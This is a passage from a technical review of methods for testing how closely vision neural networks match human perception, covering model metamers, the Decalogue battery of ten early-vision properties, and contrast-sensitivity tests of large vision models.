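The tester still has to choose a layer. For each participant, Guo and colleagues used the layer that best predicted the judgments of the other 11 people who had seen the same faces, which keeps the participant's own noise out of the choice. But they chose and scored layers on the same 72 pairs of faces, so a layer that happens to suit those pairs keeps its advantage. Middle layers did best on front-facing synthetic faces, while on turned faces some networks did best in early layers and others in late ones. On photorealistic faces, late layers did best in the two most successful networks. They conclude that no single layer corresponds to the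 representation behind people's judgments.

Their read-out was the squared Euclidean distance between the activations for two faces, and they compared only the order of the six pairs in each trial. Because the program created the faces using distances between activations, pairs that are controversial under this read-out may not be controversial under another, such as cosine similarity.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

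Controversial stimuli are used to compare networks. Another method tests a single network by looking for differences it ignores. Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they are physically different but look identical. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour, which helped scientists work out that human colour vision uses three types of sensor.

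In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they gradually changed the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activations. Later stages receive only the matched stage's output, so they match too, and the network gives both images the same label. People then chose one of 16 categories for the new image.

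A network's metamers are images or sounds generated to produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage as a natural image or sound. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. In ten vision networks, however, recognition fell from stage to stage and came close to chance at the last stages, where many of the images look like noise. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results with sounds. Changes to training or architecture made metamers easier to recognise, but in every network the late-stage ones remained much less recognisable than natural images or sounds.

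This method largely avoids the choice of layer, because the tester can make metamers for every stage and see where recognition breaks down. Getting the human result also requires no measure of distance between pictures and no trained classifier. The tester must still decide how close a match counts as identical. Feather and colleagues required the match to be far closer than between random pairs of stimuli, and the network to give the metamer and the original the same label. For networks trained without labels, they had to add a linear classifier to check this.

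Passing the test is weak evidence, however. A layer that simply copied the pixels would pass perfectly, because the only image with the same activations would be the photograph itself. Early layers do well for much the same reason. The test can detect a network that ignores too much, but not one that responds to differences people don't notice. It also has no human benchmark, because nobody can make metamers for one person's brain and show them to another, so it is unclear how recognisable they would be.

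A newer method, described by Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) in *MAME*, alters a photograph step by step until a person notices. The network supplies only the directions of change. For an early, a middle and a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading images, the researchers computed the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds together but not where in the picture they respond. They then found the three main directions in which these matrices vary across 1,000 photographs.

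In each trial, a participant saw the original and the altered picture for 200 milliseconds each, then saw one of them again and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and an error made it larger. Each of the eight participants completed 1,350 trials, with the pictures 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze.

At 4 degrees, the smallest change that people could reliably detect was 50.7 for the early layer, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.17 for the late one, in units of how much each direction normally varies between photographs. These units may not be comparable across layers, so Kamao and colleagues also used four standard image measures to compare the pictures with the originals at the point of detection. The difference was largest for the early layer on all four measures. The researchers conclude that the early layer is less well aligned with human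 vision than the later ones.

The metamer study found the largest discrepancies in late layers, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two methods detect opposite faults. The late layers of most networks discard things people notice, while this early layer responds to changes people miss. Kamao and colleagues also chose a network whose training is known to make its late metamers more recognisable.

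Part of the early-layer result may come from where the pictures appeared, because people see fine detail poorly away from the centre of gaze. The early-layer threshold rose from 50.7 at 4 degrees from the centre to 70.8 at 12 degrees, while the late-layer threshold barely changed. The result also depends on the three layers chosen and the use of the Gram matrix as the read-out, and it comes from only one network.

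### Prediction scores or controlled experiments

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, including Dujmović, object to judging networks by how well the networks predict people's errors or brain activity on a set of images. Such sets are not designed to test which features produce a good prediction, so a network may predict well using features that people don't use. Bowers and colleagues also argue that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychology. They want researchers to test networks with controlled experiments, which change one property of the stimulus at a time to test a hypothesis.

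The journal published replies alongside the article. Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of one network rules out only that hypothesis, not the whole approach. They added that networks, unlike most psychological theories, make predictions for any image. DiCarlo and colleagues, who work on Brain-Score, complained that the critics had no alternative model and proposed adding more kinds of test to a shared benchmark. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos thought both the hype and the gloom were excessive, since networks change quickly and a good model should explain as well as predict.

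Golan and colleagues are right that one failure doesn't discredit all networks, but by the same logic one network's high prediction score is little evidence for networks in general. Whether high scores carry over to other tests has to be tested. In the metamer study, the first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a brain-prediction benchmark, and all five produced late-stage metamers that people could hardly recognise.

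de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, looked for a similar link with texture. They tested whether the Gram matrices of 12 networks group 5,640 pictures into the 47 texture classes that people use, such as striped or woven. Even the best layers recovered only about half of the information in the human classes. How well a network did was unrelated to its average Brain-Score for vision (r = −0.13, p = 0.68). With 12 networks, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.5, so the study can't rule out a moderate link.

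These results support Bowers and colleagues' claim that a good prediction score is not enough. They don't show that the networks' predictions come from the wrong features, which would require finding and removing those features. RSA can be part of such work. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and two colleagues call for RSA studies that manipulate images in ways a theory suggests. For example, a tester could vary shape and texture independently, so that a network relying on texture could no longer give the same distances as a person relying on shape.

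### Batteries of classic experiments

Bowers's group has also helped make controlled experiments easier to run on networks. In 2024, Biscione and colleagues published *MindSet: Vision*, a collection of image sets and code for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology, including visual illusions. Testers can generate new versions of the images with different settings to help check that a result doesn't depend on one particular set of pictures. Vila-Tomás and colleagues took the same approach to early vision, assembling a collection of stimuli with calibrated gratings and colours.

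Stimuli from classic experiments are useful because psychologists already know which property produces the human effect. But drawings, dots and illusions are unlike the photographs most networks learn from, while the people in the original experiments had seen plenty of drawings. These stimuli may favour no particular network and still put all of them at a disadvantage, because a network can fail on unfamiliar images even if it processes photographs much as people do.

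The *MindSet: Vision* battery lets testers choose the layer and the read-out. It offers three read-outs: the similarity between the activations for two images, the network's own classification of unfamiliar images, and a trained decoder. Biscione and colleagues demonstrate all three on ResNet-152, but results from one network are weak evidence about networks in general.

The choice of read-out can determine whether an effect appears. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller when larger discs surround it. Similarity between activations can show that two such figures differ, but not that one disc looks smaller. A decoder can estimate the disc's size, but it must first be trained on other pictures. If those pictures contain surrounding discs that are unrelated to the correct answer, the decoder learns to ignore them. It could then output the true size even if the layer responds to the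 illusion as people do, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the illusion does not affect the network.

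## A complete test: ten properties of early human vision on three networks

Vila-Tomás and colleagues assembled a set of stimuli they call the Decalogue because it covers ten properties of human vision between the retina and V1. The stimuli come with a full procedure and results for three networks, so they show how the tester's decisions combine in practice. The ten properties fall into six groups.

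| Group | Properties | What human vision does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour sensitivity | 1 | Luminance sensitivity follows one broad curve over wavelength, while the red–green and yellow–blue curves change sign |
| Brightness and colour response | 2 | Responses level off and shift with the background |
| Contrast sensitivity | 3 (luminance), 4 (colour) | Band-pass for luminance, low-pass for colour |
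| Receptive fields | 5 | Some cells prefer a spot with a contrasting surround, others a small patch of stripes |
| Contrast response | 6, 7 | Perceived contrast levels off, at a height that depends on the fineness of the pattern |
| Masking | 8 (energy), 9 (fineness), 10 (orientation) | A pattern is harder to see on a background that is strong or similar to it |

One reason for choosing these ten properties is that engineers had already built competitive image and video compression on them with little further tuning, which suggests that they capture much of what early vision keeps and discards. The effects are also easy to see, so a tester can look at the stimuli and work out roughly what a human-like curve should look like.

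### Brightness on different backgrounds

Property 2 is partly about how the brightness of a grey patch (how light it looks) depends on its luminance (the physical amount of light). The stimuli are patches whose luminance increases in equal steps from 0.5 to 120 candelas per square metre, on backgrounds from 1 to 160.

On the darkest background, the first few steps look large and the later ones small, so the curve of brightness against luminance rises steeply and then levels off. On a background of 40, every patch looks darker and the curve becomes S-shaped. Its steepest part moves towards the luminance of the background, because people are best at telling patches apart when the patches are about as light as their surroundings. Vision scientists call this crispening. On still brighter backgrounds, the curve moves further to the right.

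The colour half of the property is similar. The patches vary in equal steps from white towards red or green, or towards yellow or blue. The response is S-shaped and crosses zero at the colour that looks grey. On a coloured background, the crossing point shifts.

### Patterns that hide other patterns

Masking occurs when a pattern is harder to see because it is on top of another one. In the stimuli for property 10, horizontal striped patches of 6 cycles per degree rise in contrast from 0 to 0.3 on top of noise with a contrast of 0.2. The noise has the same spatial frequency as the patch, and its orientation varies. The patch is easiest to see when the noise is at right angles to it and hardest when the two are aligned.

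The usual model of this effect is divisive normalisation, which all three networks use in some form. Each unit's input is divided by the activity of its neighbours:

yᵢ = Kᵢ·|xᵢ| / (bᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·|xⱼ|)

Here xᵢ is the input to unit i, yᵢ is its output, K sets the overall scale, b keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero when there is little activity, and Hᵢⱼ is how strongly unit j suppresses unit i.

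Suppose a layer has one unit for horizontal patterns and one for vertical ones. K is 1, b is 0.1, each unit suppresses itself with weight 1, and each suppresses the other with weight 0.25. The visibility of a horizontal patch is the Euclidean distance between the layer's responses to the patch on its background and to the background alone. These invented numbers give the following visibilities.

| Contrast of the patch | Blank background | Vertical mask, contrast 0.2 | Horizontal mask, contrast 0.2 |
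| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Visibility levels off in every column, and the aligned mask hides the patch most, as it does for people. But this result depends on the weights. If each unit suppressed the other more than itself, the vertical mask could hide the patch more than the horizontal one.

### From images to a score

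The procedure has five steps.

1. Generate the images with the published code, which calibrates their luminance, colour, contrast and fineness for a standard screen.
2. Feed them to the network and choose the layer to read.
3. For each image, compute the visibility of the test pattern with the simplest possible read-out. Vila-Tomás and colleagues used the Euclidean distance from the table above.
4. Plot visibility against luminance, contrast or frequency, with a separate curve for each background.
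5. Compare the curves with human ones, by eye and with a correlation.

For wavelength sensitivity and one of the two measurements of receptive fields, they read channels or single units directly and need no distance.

About 70% of the tests have measured human values, and for these the score is a Pearson correlation. Vila-Tomás and colleagues compute it over a whole group of curves, so that the curves' relative heights count. Suppose that at three frequencies people have sensitivities of 50, 100 and 50 for luminance and 30, 20 and 10 for yellow–blue. A network has the same luminance values but yellow–blue values of 300, 200 and 100. Each of its curves correlates perfectly with the human one, but the correlation over all six values is −0.36 because the network is far too sensitive to colour.

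Pearson correlation also doesn't change when a constant is added to all the values, so a network whose sensitivity never falls near zero, even for very fine stripes, could still score well.

For most curves measured on a changing background, the published human data are too sparse to give exact values, but the order of the curves is known. Here the score is Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

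where C is the number of pairs of curves in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. With four backgrounds there are six pairs. A network that swaps two neighbouring curves gets five pairs right and one wrong, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

### Three networks with similar designs

BioMultiLayer is a vision science model in the form of a network. Its first stage separates luminance from red–green and yellow–blue and adapts to the background. The second computes contrast, the third applies contrast sensitivity and masking by energy, and the fourth splits the image into oriented patterns of several sizes that mask each other. Its designers based the linear filters on classical psychophysics and physiology, then set the non-linear parts using contrast-masking data and human judgments of distorted images.

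PerceptNet has a similar sequence of stages, but all its weights were learned. It was trained to make the distance between its responses to an original picture and a distorted version agree with people's judgments of how distorted the picture looks.

Bio-U-Net turns an image into features with the same kind of encoder as PerceptNet. It adds a decoder that labels every pixel, and it learned to segment images taken in clear conditions.

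Comparing PerceptNet with Bio-U-Net therefore comes close to testing the effect of the task with the architecture held fixed, although the training images differ too. BioMultiLayer differs from both in how its weights were obtained, so a gap between it and the others has no single cause.

### Which layer looks human depends on the property

BioMultiLayer's first linear layer has human-like sensitivity to wavelength, as expected, because its designers defined the layer's luminance and colour channels that way. In the last layer, one channel still responds positively across a broad range of wavelengths and the other two still change sign, but the shapes of their sensitivity curves differ substantially from the human ones.

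Brightness shows the opposite pattern. In the first layer, the curves for bright backgrounds are too straight and there is no crispening, so Vila-Tomás and colleagues judge the response non-human. The fourth layer does show crispening. Testing only the first layer would therefore suggest that the network has human colour sensitivity but the wrong brightness response, while testing only the fourth would suggest nearly the reverse.

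Vila-Tomás and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that choosing a layer is straightforward in networks designed to follow the stages of vision. BioMultiLayer's first stage is designed to adapt to the background, yet the fourth reproduces brightness better. They also measure the CSF at the last layer, although the third stage applies contrast sensitivity.

The choice also affects how human-like the network looks in the summary. Their table of visual verdicts has no "non-human" mark for BioMultiLayer, even though they judged its first-layer brightness response non-human. The marks for brightness and colour match the verdicts on the fourth layer. The numerical scores, however, have separate entries for the two layers.

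PerceptNet and Bio-U-Net differ sharply just after the stage where their designers expected colour channels to emerge. One PerceptNet channel responds positively to all wavelengths, though with two peaks instead of one. Another changes sign as human colour channels do, and a third barely responds. In Bio-U-Net, the channel that should carry luminance is very noisy and the other two are clearly non-human.

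The networks also differ at the last layer, where Vila-Tomás and colleagues measured the CSFs with noise patterns at a single low contrast. BioMultiLayer's curves strongly resemble human ones. PerceptNet's luminance curve is band-pass, but so are its colour curves, and it responds much more to yellow–blue patterns than to luminance ones. Unlike human observers, Bio-U-Net responds more and more strongly as luminance patterns become finer.

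A supplement to the article extends the CSF measurements to every layer of all three networks, with six read-out strategies, so that readers can see how much the choice of layer and read-out matters. The CSFs are only two of the ten properties, and the main scores for the other eight have no such check. In *Perceptual Alignment in Artificial Vision*, a thesis from the same group, Hernández Cámara (2025) also treats the read-out strategy as one of the factors that determine alignment, alongside architecture, data and training objective.

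### Two ways to measure a receptive field

When tested with isolated points of light and colour, as in physiology, BioMultiLayer's third layer responds most strongly to spots with a contrasting surround, like cells in the LGN. Its fourth layer responds most strongly to oriented stripes of several sizes, like cells in V1. PerceptNet's last layer also has oriented filters, but they are all the same size and respond to coarse patterns, and colour information is spread across all of them.

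The psychophysical method is modelled on an experiment that Colin Blakemore and Fergus Campbell published in 1969. After people look at a grating for a while, they become less sensitive to gratings of similar frequency, which suggests that separate groups of cells handle different frequencies. A network of this kind doesn't adapt over time, so the method uses a background of one frequency instead of prolonged viewing. Vila-Tomás and colleagues tested backgrounds of 3, 6 and 12 cycles per degree. Each background reduced BioMultiLayer's sensitivity only to nearby frequencies, as in people. In PerceptNet, every background reduced sensitivity to all frequencies.

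The psychophysical method can fail a network that has the right filters. For a linear layer f,

f(test + background) − f = f(test)

so the background cancels out and the CSF never drops. A linear layer with perfect V1-like filters would show no tuning under this method, while the physiological one would find the filters immediately. Vila-Tomás and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the network having human-like contrast responses and masking (properties 6 to 10). A bad result could therefore come from the filters or from the interactions between them, and only the physiological measurement can tell which.

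Judging these curves by eye also leaves room for interpretation. The preprint, *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernandez-Cámara and colleagues, 2025), describes PerceptNet's result as filters tuned to low frequencies, while the journal version describes it as mechanisms that cover a wide band of frequencies. Both descriptions support the verdict "non-human", but they would suggest different fixes to the network.

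### When copying the human experiment is a mistake

Testers also have to decide whether to reproduce a human experiment literally or simplify it. Colour vision shows that literal reproduction is not always safer, even though it treats the network and the person alike.

In the 1950s, Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich showed observers light of a single wavelength and asked them to cancel its hue by adding other coloured lights. If a light looks reddish, the observer adds green until the red disappears. The amounts needed at each wavelength form a red–green curve and a yellow–blue curve, and many scientists took these curves as measurements of colour channels in the brain.

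Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, ran the experiment on networks. For each wavelength λ, a program looked for the weights w that minimise

‖R(grey) − R(light of wavelength λ + Σ w_c·light c)‖

where R is the network's response and the sum runs over four cancelling lights at 475, 500, 580 and 700 nanometres. A negative weight means adding that light to the grey instead. The networks they tested simply copied their input to their output, so they had no colour processing of their own. Their curves were still remarkably similar to the human ones. This was true whether the input was ordinary digital RGB values, the responses of the eye's three types of cone, or a code that already had red–green and yellow–blue channels.

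A network that responds differently to every colour can match the mixture to grey only if the two are already the same at its input. The weights then depend only on the input sensors and the cancelling lights, not on anything the network computes afterwards. As the researchers moved the lights away from the classical wavelengths, the curves became less and less like the human ones. A literal copy of the experiment would therefore give a high human-likeness score to a network that does nothing.

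The idealised alternative is to present lights of equal energy and record how strongly each channel responds. Nobody can do this with a human observer, but in a network it shows what the channels do. The difficulty is finding human data to compare these responses with. For the colour half of property 1, the Decalogue uses Hurvich and Jameson's curves as the correct answer. If those curves mostly reflect the eye's photoreceptors and the choice of lights, as the 2023 paper argues, they are a poor standard for the inner channels of any network.

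It is also unclear which kind of experiment produced the published colour curves. According to a caption in the article, they come from hue cancellation, but the main text describes reading the channels directly. Direct reading seems more likely, because the 2023 result implies that almost any network that can solve the cancellation task should produce human-like curves, and Bio-U-Net's are clearly non-human.

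### The results

This table gives the verdicts that Vila-Tomás and colleagues reached by looking at the curves. A cell has two verdicts where different layers, colour channels or measurements gave different results.

| Property | BioMultiLayer | PerceptNet | Bio-U-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Wavelength sensitivity | Yes / partly | Partly / no | No |
| 2. Brightness and colour response | Yes / partly | Partly | Partly / no |
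| 3. Luminance contrast sensitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Colour contrast sensitivity | Yes | Partly | No |
| 5. Receptive fields | Yes | Partly / no | Partly / no |
| 6. Levelling off with contrast | Yes | No | Yes / no |
| 7. Order of frequencies | Yes | No | Partly |
| 8. Masking by energy | Yes | No | Partly |
| 9. Masking by fineness | Partly | No | No |
| 10. Masking by orientation | Partly | No | No |

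PerceptNet's responses to luminance patterns grow in proportion to contrast or faster, instead of levelling off, and a stronger mask sometimes increases them. Bio-U-Net shows human-like masking for patterns of 3 cycles per degree but not for patterns of 12. In both networks, noise oriented almost at right angles to the test pattern reduces the response more than aligned noise does.

The numerical scores run from −1 to 1. Their unweighted average is 0.68 ± 0.14 for BioMultiLayer, 0.26 ± 0.26 for PerceptNet and 0.20 ± 0.34 for Bio-U-Net. Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared the networks with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. BioMultiLayer differs significantly from PerceptNet (p = 0.008) and from Bio-U-Net (p = 0.007), but PerceptNet and Bio-U-Net do not differ significantly (p = 0.26).

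The p-values are probably too small, because the test assumes that the scores are independent, but they are not. Properties 8 to 10 have the same Pearson scores because all three use the same curves without a mask, and some properties contribute several related scores. The test also compares three particular networks, so it cannot show whether another PerceptNet, trained from different random weights, would score the same.

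Vila-Tomás and colleagues rank PerceptNet above Bio-U-Net and explain that rating distortions is a more basic visual task than segmentation. The numbers don't support a firm ranking of the two, and the order depends on which properties are averaged. The following results come from the table above, counting "yes" as 1, "partly" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and averaging the two verdicts where a cell has two.

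| Properties averaged | BioMultiLayer | PerceptNet | Bio-U-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |

BioMultiLayer scores highest on every selection of properties, so its lead doesn't depend on which ones are averaged. Of the other two networks, PerceptNet is well ahead on the first five properties and behind on the last five. Vila-Tomás and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of properties is always somewhat arbitrary, and in their supplement they resample the scores to show how the selection affects the test's ability to separate networks.

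Correlations can also hide errors that are obvious in a plot. PerceptNet's red–green curves on different backgrounds are in the right order and get a good rank correlation, but they are nearly straight where the human curves are S-shaped. Neither correlation captures the change of slope in crispening. The article therefore recommends checking the curves by eye as well as computing the score.

### How far the test is independent of training

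Vila-Tomás and colleagues called for tests that are independent of a network's training data and goal. Their own tests are independent in one respect, because nobody chose the stimuli or the human answers to suit a particular network.

The results still depend on a network's training images. Bio-U-Net trained only on clear-day images, which Vila-Tomás and colleagues think may partly explain its poor masking. They also note that ordinary 8-bit photographs cover a small range of light levels, so a network trained on them may not develop the strong non-linear responses that people need outdoors. A network can therefore fail because its architecture or task is unlike human vision, or because its training images lacked the fog or glare that people have seen.

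BioMultiLayer had the opposite advantage. Vila-Tomás and colleagues say that properties 1 and 5 were largely built into it. They consider its human-like CSFs more impressive, because nobody fitted the overall curves. But the network has a stage for contrast sensitivity, and its designers used masking data to set some of its other parameters, so its design probably explains part of its lead on contrast sensitivity and masking too. Even so, it only partly passed the two hardest masking tests.

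BioMultiLayer is still useful as a control, even though it was built from the same science as the test. It passes most of the test with the Euclidean read-out, so the low scores of the other two networks are not simply a fault of the stimuli or the read-out.

The test also loses its independence once someone uses it to improve a network. BioMultiLayer's colour responses on a grey background were too steep, so Vila-Tomás and colleagues changed b in the first layer's normalisation. Changing it in one direction smoothed the curves and improved the scores, while changing it in the other made both worse. This is a strength of the method, since they could not have worked out which number to change from a single overall score. They also suggest training networks on a conventional goal and then fine-tuning them to reproduce the ten properties. A high score would then be weak evidence that a network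 is human-like, unless the tester had kept some of the properties out of the training.

Constraining the architecture is another way to make a network more human-like. In *Parametric PerceptNet* (2024), the Valencia group replaced PerceptNet's free weights with functions from vision science, which have about 10,000 times fewer parameters. The new version predicted image quality at a state-of-the-art level and met every requirement of human vision that the group tested. The original had learned to predict the same kind of human ratings, but it could not be interpreted as a model of vision.

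### Similar tests on large networks

Vila-Tomás and colleagues cite two similar 2025 projects from Rafał Mantiuk's group at Cambridge. In one, Hammou, Cai and colleagues examined whether image and video quality metrics model low-level human vision. The other is the study in which Cai and colleagues tested 45 large vision models. The Cambridge group focuses on numerical comparison, while the Decalogue is also meant to let testers see what is wrong with a curve.

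Cai and colleagues ran nine tests. Six concern the detection of faint patterns and vary their fineness, colour, size or background luminance. Two concern masking, and one asks which contrasts look equally strong at different frequencies. They took the features that each model's image encoder produces for a test image and a reference image, F_T and F_R, and computed the angle between them:

S = (1/π)·arccos( F_T·F_R / (‖F_T‖·‖F_R‖) )

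S is 0 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. For the detection score, Cai and colleagues multiply the human threshold contrast by factors from 0.5 to 2 and compute the rank correlation between the factor and S over all frequencies. They don't use S at the threshold itself because some models give 0 for most patterns near it. A network scores close to 1 if S rises with contrast and is similar at the human threshold for every frequency.

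None of the models examined closely had a human-like contrast sensitivity function (CSF). DINOv2 and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion were roughly band-pass for luminance, while OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was inconsistent across frequencies. At contrasts well above threshold, people see coarse and fine stripes as about equally strong, and only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came close to this. DINOv2 variants were the most human-like overall. Scores varied widely among variants of the same model and seemed unrelated to their size or their performance on other tasks.

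The reference was ColorVideoVDP, a quality metric that explicitly models early human vision, much like BioMultiLayer in the Decalogue. It beat the large models on almost all the detection tests, but some variants of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP matched or exceeded it on masking.

The large models did best on masking, but PerceptNet failed all three masking tests in the Decalogue and Bio-U-Net failed two. Cai and colleagues suggest that networks learn masking because overlapping patterns are common in photographs, while faint patterns on a plain background are rare. If so, networks still do better on fixed stimuli from vision science when those stimuli resemble their training data.

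The read-out could be another reason. Cai and colleagues also tried two distances, including the Euclidean one, and kept the angle because its results agreed best with the human data. An angle can produce masking even when the network itself does not. Suppose a layer is linear, and the plain grey screen, the mask and the test patch contribute responses of lengths 1, m and t, all at right angles to each other. Adding the patch then turns the response by an angle whose tangent is t/√(1 + m²), while the Euclidean distance it adds is t regardless of the mask. The table shows how strong the patch must be to reach a tangent of 0.1 or a distance of 0.1.

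| Response to the mask, m | Patch response needed, angle | Patch response needed, distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With the angle, the threshold stays nearly flat for weak masks and then rises in step with the mask, roughly like the human masking curve. With the Euclidean distance, the same layer shows no masking. The right-angle assumption is most plausible when the mask is random noise, which is also the masking test where the large models agreed best with people.

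The read-out can't fully explain why DINOv2 matches the human masking data, because Cai and colleagues used the angle for every model and most of them did not match the data well. Scoring DINOv2's masking with the Euclidean distance, and scoring an untrained copy of DINOv2 with the angle, would show how much of the match comes from training.
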